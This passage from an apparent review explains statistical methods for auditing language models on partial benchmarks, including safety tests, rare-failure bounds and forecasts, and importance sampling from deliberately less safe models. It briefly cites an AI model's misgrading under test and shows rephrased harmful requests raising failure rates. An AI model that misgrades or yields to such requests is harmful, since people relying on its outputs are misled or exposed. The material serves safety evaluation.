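4. keep the subset whose five averages are closest to those of the pool, and run the model under audit on that subset alone.

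For subsets of 10%, BestRand lowered the average error from 3.17 to 2.67 points on text benchmarks, from 2.94 to 2.61 on multimodal ones and from 5.48 to 4.82 on agent benchmarks. It also roughly halved the risk of a large error, averaged over comparisons with random sampling and two methods that select items by their past results. The study counts an error as large if it exceeds the average error of random sampling or falls in the range of random sampling's worst 30% of draws.

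For a single audit, BestRand's improvement does not justify new probe runs. By the standard-error formula, the auditor could match its improvement on the text benchmarks by running about 271 random prompts instead of 200. BestRand would save her those 71 runs but require 4,000 runs of the probe models, twice as many as a full evaluation of her own model. If a probe run costs as much as any other, the subset would have to be used on about 56 models before the savings covered the cost of the probe runs. The method makes more sense for a developer who tests new versions every week, or for an auditor who already has item-by-item results from older models.

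BestRand also depends on an assumption about the probes: that their scores predict which items are hard for the models under test. Ling and colleagues express this as *R*², the share of the variation in item difficulty that a linear combination of the probes' scores explains. If the chosen subset matched the probes' full-set averages perfectly, then under the theory's assumptions the remaining common shift would have a standard deviation of

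√(1 − *R*²) × its original value

With *R*² = 0.75, half of it would remain. Matching the probes also does little to reduce errors specific to one model. This may explain why BestRand helped much more on TruthfulQA, where the models' errors cluster, than on GPQA. For random subsets containing a fifth of the questions, it lowered the average error from 2.35 to 1.64 points on TruthfulQA, but only from 3.12 to 3.00 on GPQA.

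The assumption held up reasonably well when the probes differed from the models under test. With older models as probes for newer ones, the average error at 20% was 1.73 points, against 2.01 for random sampling. With probes from different model families, it was 1.70 against 1.97. But most of the 70 benchmarks measure knowledge or skill, and the assumption is less safe for an audit that looks for new kinds of failure. If all five probes refused every dangerous request in the pool, every candidate subset would match equally well, and choosing among them would be no better than random. The researchers recommend reporting full-benchmark results for final evaluations when feasible.

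### Single benchmarks at several sizes

Studies of single benchmarks give a closer check on the standard error. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers test it repeatedly on 519 questions, and each run takes about three hours. Using 287 recorded runs, the researchers drew random subsets of the questions in several sizes, 20 times over, and measured how far each subset's pass rate was from the complete run's.

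| Questions run | Measured error | Error predicted from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | – |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.81 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| 350 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The predictions use the standard-error formula with the finite-population correction. Without the correction, it would predict an error of 1.57 points for 350 questions, far more than the measured 0.93. The size of the errors is also plausible, since the formula gives the 2.94 points found at 100 questions if the pass rate is about 79% (or 21%).

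In *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025) sampled from 10% to 100% of a set of 4,000 multiple-choice questions about water engineering. They made ten draws at each size and took the same share of every question type in every subfield. They recommend using at least 30% of the questions, because from that size upwards their error bars, which show the standard deviation between draws, spanned no more than 5 points.

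For the overall score, that advice is stricter than necessary. The two models in this check scored 79.6% and 73.6% on the full set. For a random 10%, or 400 questions, the formula gives standard errors of 1.9 and 2.1 points, so a bar reaching one standard error each way would span only about 4 points. The larger sample is needed for the smallest category, questions that require reasoning and calculation. The published accuracies imply that these make up about 18% of the set, so a 30% sample contains roughly 210 of them. For that many questions, the formula predicts bars of 4.4 and 5.0 points for the two models, in agreement with Hu and colleagues' results. An auditor who wants to report a failure rate for each category of harm would likewise need to base the sample size on the smallest category.

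Random subsets are much less useful for detecting small improvements. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examines two gains in answering questions about long videos, which measured 3.5 and 6.5 points on the first 200 items of a benchmark but 1.2 and 1.7 points on all 900. Compared with 20,000 random subsets of 200 drawn from the 900 results, the early figures fell at the 82nd and 94th percentiles, so chance could explain why both were higher than the full-benchmark gains.

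In about a third of the draws, the improvement looked like a loss (35.8% for the smaller gain and 31.9% for the larger). Only 2.8% of the draws gave a statistically significant difference. With 200 items, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was 8.5 points, several times larger than either full-set gain.

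## Do selected test items predict the full result better than random ones?

Selected items can predict the full result better than random ones, but mostly when the model being tested resembles models already evaluated on the full test. For such models, the best selection methods have about 40% less average error than a small random sample. For a model stronger than all the earlier ones, most selection methods do worse than the average of a random sample, and several have about three times its error.

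All these methods start from a record of how earlier models did on each item. Suppose the auditor has such a record for 80 older models on her 2,000 safety prompts, and can run only 100 of those prompts on a new model. She can use the record to choose the 100 prompts, to turn the 100 results into an estimate for all 2,000, or both.

### Four ways to use earlier results

Anchor Points, which Vivek and colleagues introduced in 2024, clusters test items by how earlier models performed on them. If each model tended to pass or fail all the items in a group, one item can stand in for the group. The evaluator runs the most central item of each group and weights its result by the group's size. If one group held 60 of the 2,000 prompts, a failure on its representative would add 3 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

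Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams and psychological tests, describes each item by numbers of its own. In the two-parameter logistic model, the chance that a model responds safely to a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, meaning how safe it is. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely, and the discrimination *a* sets how steeply that chance rises with ability near *b*. The table applies the formula to three invented prompts and two invented models.

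| Prompt | *a* | *b* | Less safe model (*θ* = 0.5) | Safer model (*θ* = 1.5) | Information at *θ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 27% | 73% | 1.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 44% | 56% | 0.06 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.01 |

Prompt A separates the two models well. Prompt B is just as difficult but barely separates them, and prompt C is so easy that both models nearly always pass. The last column gives the Fisher information, *a*²P(1 − P), which measures how much one response narrows down the estimate of a model's ability. The standard error of that estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information, so reducing it to 0.5 would take four prompts like A, 64 like B or about 400 like C.

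In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) group items by their fitted parameters and run the item nearest the centre of each group. They estimate the new model's ability from the results and use the formula to calculate its chance of success on every item they did not run. Their combined method mixes these predictions with a cluster average like that of Anchor Points. *tinyBenchmarks* reports that 100 selected questions estimate a model's score on MMLU's 14,000 questions with an average error under 2%. For a model that answers between half and three-quarters of the questions correctly, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by 3.5 to 4 points on average.

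Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, is adaptive. The evaluator starts with a middling estimate of the model's ability, runs the item that is most informative at that level, grades the response, updates the estimate and repeats. A safe response raises the estimate, so the next item tends to be harder. The evaluator has to grade each response before choosing the next item, and because each model gets its own set of items, she loses most of the benefit of comparing two models item by item.

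Regression needs no special selection. The auditor draws 100 prompts at random. For each of the 80 older models, she knows the results on those prompts and the failure rate on all 2,000, so she can fit weights that predict the second from the first:

predicted full rate = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀

Each *x* is 1 if the model failed on that prompt and 0 if not. The plain average is the special case in which *w*₀ is zero and every other weight is 1/100. Because there are more weights than older models, many sets of weights would fit those models' results perfectly. Ridge regression selects a single set by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large weights.

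These methods normally need earlier results on the same items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) instead proposes comparing models through numerical representations of their stored responses, even if the models answered different items.

### When the new model resembles the old ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using item-by-item results for at least 84 models on each. In their first test, they treated a random three-quarters of the models as already evaluated and used each method to estimate the full scores of the rest from 50 items per model. The plain average of 50 random items missed the full score by a mean of 4.8 points, compared with 2.9 for ridge regression on 50 random items.

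Choosing the items carefully did little to improve on this. When Zhang and colleagues tried 10,000 random subsets and kept the one that gave the best regression, the error fell only to 2.7 points. The combined method from *tinyBenchmarks* had an error of 3.3. The weighted average from Anchor Points had an error of 4.9, no better than a plain random sample.

Regression on a random sample reduced the error by an average of 37% across the benchmarks, about as much as using two and a half times as many random items would. Zhang and colleagues' own averages do not support their claim that a random sample of twice the size outperforms every other method. The error with 100 random items was 3.3 points, which is higher than with regression on 50. The claim is closer to true at the next size up, where the error was 2.1 points with 200 random items and 2.0 to 2.1 for the best methods with 100.

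Selection can help more if the items are chosen to suit the regression. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) add items one at a time, preferring those whose results are most informative about the full score and overlap least with the items already chosen. Their regression also uses pairs of items, since passing two particular questions may be more informative than passing each one separately. On seven benchmarks, with 30 earlier models and a tenth of the items, the average error was 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the plain average of random items.

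The method did just as well when tested on models from a family, such as Google's or Meta's, that was not represented among the earlier ones. But the researchers had chosen the 30 earlier models to span the whole range of scores, so the new families probably contained few models much stronger or weaker than all 30.

### When the new model is stronger

Auditors often test models that are more capable than any on record. To imitate this situation, Zhang and colleagues treated the weakest half of the models as the earlier ones and tested each method on the top 30%. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao repeated the exercise on their seven benchmarks. The table gives average errors in points. The first two columns of figures are for 50 items, and the last two are for a tenth of each benchmark.

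| Method | Zhang: similar models | Zhang: stronger models | Bowyer: similar models | Bowyer: stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| Items selected for regression | – | – | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| *tinyBenchmarks*, combined method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
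| Corrected random sample (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The methods with the smallest errors on models similar to the earlier ones had some of the largest errors on stronger models. Running more items barely helped them. When the sample grew from 50 to 200 items, the error of the plain average fell from 4.6 to 2.0 points, while that of regression on a random sample fell only from 13.6 to 11.1. Most of the remaining error is therefore bias. If no earlier model scored above 60%, the data contain no example of the item results that go with a score of 85%, and the penalty on large weights pulls every prediction towards the earlier models' average.

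Selected items can give poor estimates even without a wide gap in ability between the earlier models and the tested ones. When Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao drew the earlier models from the bottom 70%, which reached up to the level where the tested models began, their method's estimates were still off by 7.6 points. When the earlier models were the weakest half, the method also ranked about 24% of the pairs of strong models in the wrong order, compared with 8% of pairs in the test with similar models. Random samples ranked about 12% of pairs in the wrong order in both tests.

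Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found that their method tends to underestimate the highest scores and overestimate the lowest. They advise against using it for models much better or much worse than the earlier ones. In a safety audit, overestimating low scores matters more, because a model much less safe than its predecessors would look safer than it is.

### Correcting a random sample

The last method in the table had a smaller error than the plain average in all four tests. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a statistical technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). Inverse propensity weighting weights each sampled item by one over its chance of selection, which for a simple random sample amounts to the plain average. AIPW adds a correction based on predictions.

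The regression here works differently from the one above. It treats each prompt as a data point, and predicts the new model's result on a prompt from the older models' results on that same prompt. The auditor would:

1. draw 100 prompts at random and run the new model on them;
2. fit the regression on those 100 prompts;
3. use it to predict the new model's result on all 2,000 prompts, including the 100;
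4. calculate the estimate below.

estimate = sample average + (average prediction for the full set − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose 12 of the 100 sampled responses are failures, and the predictions average 13% for the sample and 15% for the full set. The estimate is then 12% + (15% − 13%) = 14%. The term in brackets estimates how much easier or harder the sample is than the full set, and here the sample was probably a little easier.

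If the regression put every failure probability 5 points too high, the excess would cancel inside the brackets. If the older models' results didn't help predict failures, the predictions would be nearly the same for every prompt and the estimate would return to about 12%. This is why the method still works on stronger models. Statisticians call such an estimator consistent because it approaches the true value as the sample grows, even if the predictions are poor.

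The correction reduces error more when the predictions are better. When the sample is a small part of the set, the correction can remove at most a share *ρ*² of the variance, where *ρ* is the correlation between predicted and actual results. A correlation of 0.5 could remove up to a quarter of the variance, which would lower the standard error by 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar improvement on the stronger models. With 50 items, the correction reduced the error by 12.6% and was more accurate than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. With 200 items, it reduced the error by 2.3%. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao also tested stronger models and found a gain small enough to be chance.

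Reducing the error by 12.6% is equivalent to testing about 31% more items. As with BestRand, this gain is worthwhile for a single audit only if the older models' results already exist.

### Putting two models in the right order

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know which of two models is better. A subset can overestimate both scores by 5 points and still rank the models correctly, so average error is a poor measure of how well it ranks them. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore measures the minimum detectable ability difference, which is the smallest gap between two models' full scores at which the subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time.

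The minimum detectable difference is calculated from every pair of test models. The pairs are sorted into bins half a point wide by the gap between their full scores. The minimum detectable difference is the centre of the lowest bin in which the subset and the full benchmark agree on which model is better at least 80% of the time. The records covered 366 models on MMLU and 470 on the three other benchmarks. The main results use up to 300 of these as earlier models, with 50 random splits of models and items.

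With only 10 items, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro (a harder successor with 12,032 questions), 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (5,761 questions, mostly on reasoning) or 6.5 on GPQA. The paper's abstract gives 4 points for BIG-Bench Hard, but the detailed results give 6. Anchor Points was the best method at this size, and the others were far behind. On MMLU, models had to be at least 12.5 points apart to be ranked reliably with the selection method from *tinyBenchmarks*, and 20 points apart with random items.

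Selection helps a lot in very small subsets, but the advantage disappears at about 250 items, or 200 on GPQA, which has only 448 questions. From that size up, random sampling is competitive, with a minimum detectable difference of 2 points or less. At 1,000 items, Anchor Points is the worst method. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its groups become too uneven in size. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the 1,000 groups contained a single question, while the largest 100 together contained half of all the questions, so one answer in a large group stood in for dozens of others.

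Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is a much lower standard than the 80% power described earlier. If errors follow a bell curve, the ranking standard requires a true gap of only about 0.84 standard errors, while 80% power requires 2.8. A random subset that correctly ranks models 2 points apart 80% of the time would therefore need a gap of nearly 7 points for 80% power.

Evaluators often compare models of similar size, which tend to have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), all trained to follow instructions. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method had a minimum detectable difference of 5 points or more, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. For each of those pairs, the chance that a subset ranks the two models correctly is probably below 80%,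 though this doesn't mean it would get all of them wrong. Even with 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were too close to rank reliably.

Yauney and colleagues also tested whether the selected items were useful beyond the set of questions they were chosen from. Subsets chosen from one half of a benchmark ranked models almost as well on the other half. But the researchers split the earlier and tested models at random, so these results come from the favourable case above, in which the new models resemble the old.

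### Predicting one benchmark from others

An evaluator can also skip a benchmark and estimate its score from other benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Where enough models had taken the same benchmarks, two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation between models. The first reflects general capability. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition maths and web research towards the other.

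Their method, BenchPress, fills in the missing scores. It first converts each percentage score *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts the benchmarks on a common scale. Each prediction is then a sum of four parts:

predicted score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + two-factor correction

The offsets capture how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. The correction is the sum of two products, each of a number for the model and a number for the benchmark. The method fits these numbers to the known scores.

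BenchPress predicts a model's other published scores from its results on five benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five gives a median error of 4.55 points. The median error was 4.83 points in a harder test on 27 newly released models, where BenchPress used only data from before each release plus five of the new model's scores.

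These are medians, so half of the predictions miss by more, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a few misses are very large. Running even a small part of the benchmark itself usually gives a more accurate estimate. The random 10% samples of text benchmarks in the last section had an average error of 3.17 points, or a median of about 2.7 if the errors follow a bell curve.

The published scores also come from tests with different prompts, settings and software, and changing the software alone can shift a score by more than 5 points. BenchPress therefore predicts what a developer or leaderboard would probably publish. It is useful for deciding which benchmarks to run, but its predictions call for more caution in a safety audit. A benchmark labelled "Safety" is among the five that follow the general-capability factor least, and a predicted score cannot show which prompts a model fails.

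### Selected items in safety tests

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, fitted the item parameters on the other models, and ranked the ten by their results on a subset of the items. They compared this ranking with the one from the full benchmark using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

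The paper's main claim is that adaptive testing cuts the number of items by at least 80% on every benchmark where it can reach a correlation of 0.90. The table shows how many items adaptive testing needed and how well the same number of random items did.

| Benchmark | All items | Items needed by adaptive testing | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
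| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing was clearly better than random sampling on three of the six benchmarks. On HarmBench, random sampling did equally well. On SafetyBench, the adaptive method had not reached 0.90 when the researchers stopped at 3,000 items, while random sampling reached it with about 556. The claimed 80% savings excludes SafetyBench.

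Much of the reduction in test items also has little to do with selection. On AIR-Bench, 38 random prompts gave a correlation of 0.93 with the full result, using less than 1% of the items and no earlier results. Models that differ widely are easy to rank roughly.

A correlation of 0.90 also allows considerable mistakes. For ten models, Spearman's formula is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / 990

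If the safest of the ten models dropped to fourth place and the next three each moved up one, the squared rank differences would add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the correlation would still be 0.93. If every neighbouring pair swapped places (first with second, third with fourth), the correlation would be 0.94.

More importantly for an audit, a high rank correlation does not show that failure rates on the subset match those on the full set. If every model failed twice as often on the subset as on the full set, the rank correlation would still be 1. The adaptive method makes such distortions likely because it selects prompts that a model of the estimated ability has a fair chance of failing. An auditor could use the fitted formula to convert the estimated ability back into a failure rate for the full set, as in *tinyBenchmarks*, but a high rank correlation would not show how accurate that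 rate was.

The Anthropic Red Team benchmark, a set of hostile conversations written by people, poses another difficulty because 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that these models' abilities, as estimated with item response theory, still range from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of that spread reflects clear differences, such as between a model that failed on 43 of the 1,000 prompts (a safety score of 0.957) and one that failed on a single prompt (0.999).

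However, the ability scale can magnify tiny differences among the safest models. The logistic curve works in log-odds, where a drop from 3 failures in 1,000 to 1 is as large as a drop from 500 to 250. Chance or a couple of grading mistakes could easily produce the first change but not the second. This happens because a prompt that a model almost never fails, such as Prompt C in the earlier table, gives almost no information about the model's ability.

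The single ability score is also a simplification. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may resist direct harmful requests but still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Two models with the same score could therefore fail in different ways.

Selecting items based on earlier results has another drawback when the aim is to discover new failures. For their fixed subsets, which are the same for every model, Spagliardi and colleagues discard any item whose results have a variance of 0.01 or less across models. With at most 82 models per benchmark, this removes exactly the items on which all the models had the same result. Those items can't help rank the earlier models, but if a new model has a fault that none of its predecessors had, it may show up only on items that all of them passed. A random sample would have a chance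 of including some of these.

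## What does a small sample say about rare failures?

Although a small sample can reveal a failure, finding none doesn't prove that the failure never happens. If 100 random tests find no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

### No failures in *n* tests

If a model fails at rate *p*, one random test comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability is 5%:

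(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00, to two decimal places. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. The last column of the table assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts.

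| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The limit is the highest rate consistent with the results, so the true rate may be far lower. Some statisticians use a slightly higher limit. Bland (2013), in *Detecting a single event*, sets the probability of a clean sample at 2.5% instead of 5%, to match the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. That gives a limit of about 3.7/*n*, or 3.6% for 100 clean tests.

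If the auditor found no failures in a random sample of 100 of her 2,000 prompts, the result would be consistent with up to 57 failures in the full set, provided each prompt always gets the same response. If her sample came in groups and gave only as much information as 33 independent prompts, the upper limit on the general failure rate would rise to roughly 9%.

Published safety tests often find no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading, one of the behaviours under test, in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930. In their own example, they trained a small model to write code that compares secret tokens safely. Testing the original and retrained models 2,000 times each usually produced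 no failures, so it could not show whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to settle the question by counting failures directly.

### The chance of seeing a failure at all

If a model fails each random test with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100 tests. If ten auditors each ran 100 random prompts on such a model, about nine would find no failures.

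| True failure rate | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If an auditor finds one failure and confirms that it isn't a false alarm from the grader, that proves the model can fail in that way. No number of clean tests could prove that it can't. But one failure is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. For 1 failure in 100 random tests, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18.

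Even that interval does not apply if a tester found the failure by searching for it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a search can also turn up failures too rare to matter in practice.

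### Asking the same question again

A user whose request the model refuses can send it again. If each attempt has the same independent probability *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1%, this is 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

The formula goes wrong when someone applies an average failure rate to prompts whose failure rates differ. If every prompt in a set fails 1% of the time, about 63% of the prompts will have failed at least once after 100 attempts at each. If one prompt in 100 always fails and the others never do, the average failure rate is still 1%, but only 1% of the prompts will ever fail, however many attempts the auditor makes. Running each prompt once gives a failure rate of about 1% in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell from that result which case applies.

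The correct share is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ over the prompts, where *p*ᵢ is the failure probability of prompt *i*. This is never higher than the simple formula's result for the average rate. The simple formula works if each attempt uses a new prompt drawn at random. For a fixed list of prompts, each tried once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk.

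Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repeating requests to five small open models. They used 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks. For each request, they graded one response generated by always choosing the most likely next token and 10,000 generated with ordinary randomness.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
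|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In 10,000 attempts each, 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B produced no harmful responses. If every request had a 0.3% chance of a harmful response, each would almost certainly have produced at least one, so the risk must be concentrated in a minority of requests. By the rule of three, the requests that produced none could still have failure rates of up to 3 in 10,000. These results also depend heavily on the grader, since one false alarm in 10,000 responses is enough to put a request in the last column.

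Small changes of wording can also shift the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues tested this by having another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of harm was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 alternatives.

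### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues use the differences between prompts to predict failures that have not yet appeared. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to a larger number of prompts.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that for large *n*

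−log *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*⁻ᶜ

where *A* and *c* are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, which shows that the highest values in a large sample usually follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, and fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in a thousand (10⁻³). The exponent halves, from −6 to −3, when the prompts are ten times rarer. If it keeps halving with each tenfold step, one prompt in 10,000 will have a failure probability above 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, and one in 100,000 will have one above 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 18%. If a model looked safe on 1,000 prompts, its first 100,000 prompts would then probably include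 one that it fails about 18% of the time.

The main test covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The method used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Sampling responses to so many prompts would have taken too much computation, so the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence.

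The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the probabilities.

In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 real responses per prompt and checked them for a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, probably because the failure probabilities were much higher, which limited how far off the estimates could be.

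The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. Jones and colleagues tested it only on deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the evaluation, far short of the billions of requests a popular model receives.

Angell and colleagues tested a similar forecast in 2026 with their 7,725 rephrased requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict the chance that at least one of the other 70% would exceed a given probability of harm, and they report that the predictions were reliable. This test was much easier because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and the random split probably put versions of the same request in both.

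### Testing more of the risky prompts

An auditor who knows which kinds of prompts are likely to cause failures can test more of them and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose that 1% of real requests are attacks, that the model fails on 5% of them, and that it almost never fails on ordinary requests. The overall failure rate is then about 0.05%. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about ten attacks and show no failures 61% of the time.

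If the auditor instead tests 500 attacks and 500 ordinary requests, she can expect 25 failures. She then weights each result:

weight = share of that kind in real use / share of that kind in the sample

An attack gets a weight of 1%/50% = 0.02, and an ordinary request gets 99%/50% = 1.98. The estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.05%, with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. A plain random sample would need over 50,000 requests to match that precision.

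The standard error of 0.01 percentage points depends on her belief that ordinary requests are almost always safe, and the sample is too small to check that belief. She found no failures in 500 ordinary requests, but the upper limit on their failure rate is still 0.6%, which is 12 times her overall estimate. A single failure among them would have raised that estimate by about 0.2 percentage points, to five times its current value.

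*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that chooses what to oversample automatically. The method starts with a small number of tests, finds the kinds of input on which the model tends to fail, and shifts the next round of sampling towards them. The paper reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. To match that precision, direct sampling would need between 10 million and 100 million tests, enough to find about 10,000 failures. The method works because failures on these tests are systematic, and it would help much less if they were scattered evenly across the inputs.

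### Sampling from a less safe model

The same weighting can apply to a model's responses. In importance sampling, the auditor samples from a distribution that produces more failures than the original model does, and weights each failure by how much less likely it is under the original model. Suppose a deliberately unsafe version of a model writes a certain harmful response 1% of the time, and the original would write it once in a million responses. Each appearance of that response in the sample then counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

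Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began this line of work with the simpler problem of estimating how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular next token. They measured the tokens' true probabilities on about 4.3 billion random inputs and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

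The researchers compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The best extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by QLD.

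Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested importance sampling in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and got less favourable results. The method's estimates were often exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search found no input that triggered them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

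Parulekar and Liu propose a third approach, which estimates the chance of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, could be the last of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Their method generally did better than QLD when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but worse when underestimates were penalized heavily. QLD may therefore be the better choice for a safety audit, where missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

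Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole responses. They made a model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activations, and chose the strength that should give the most stable importance weights. The estimates generally agreed with direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the direct counts used only 10,000 responses per request, so a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once. The comparison also left out requests with no failures in the direct count, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, some of which are far below one in a million.

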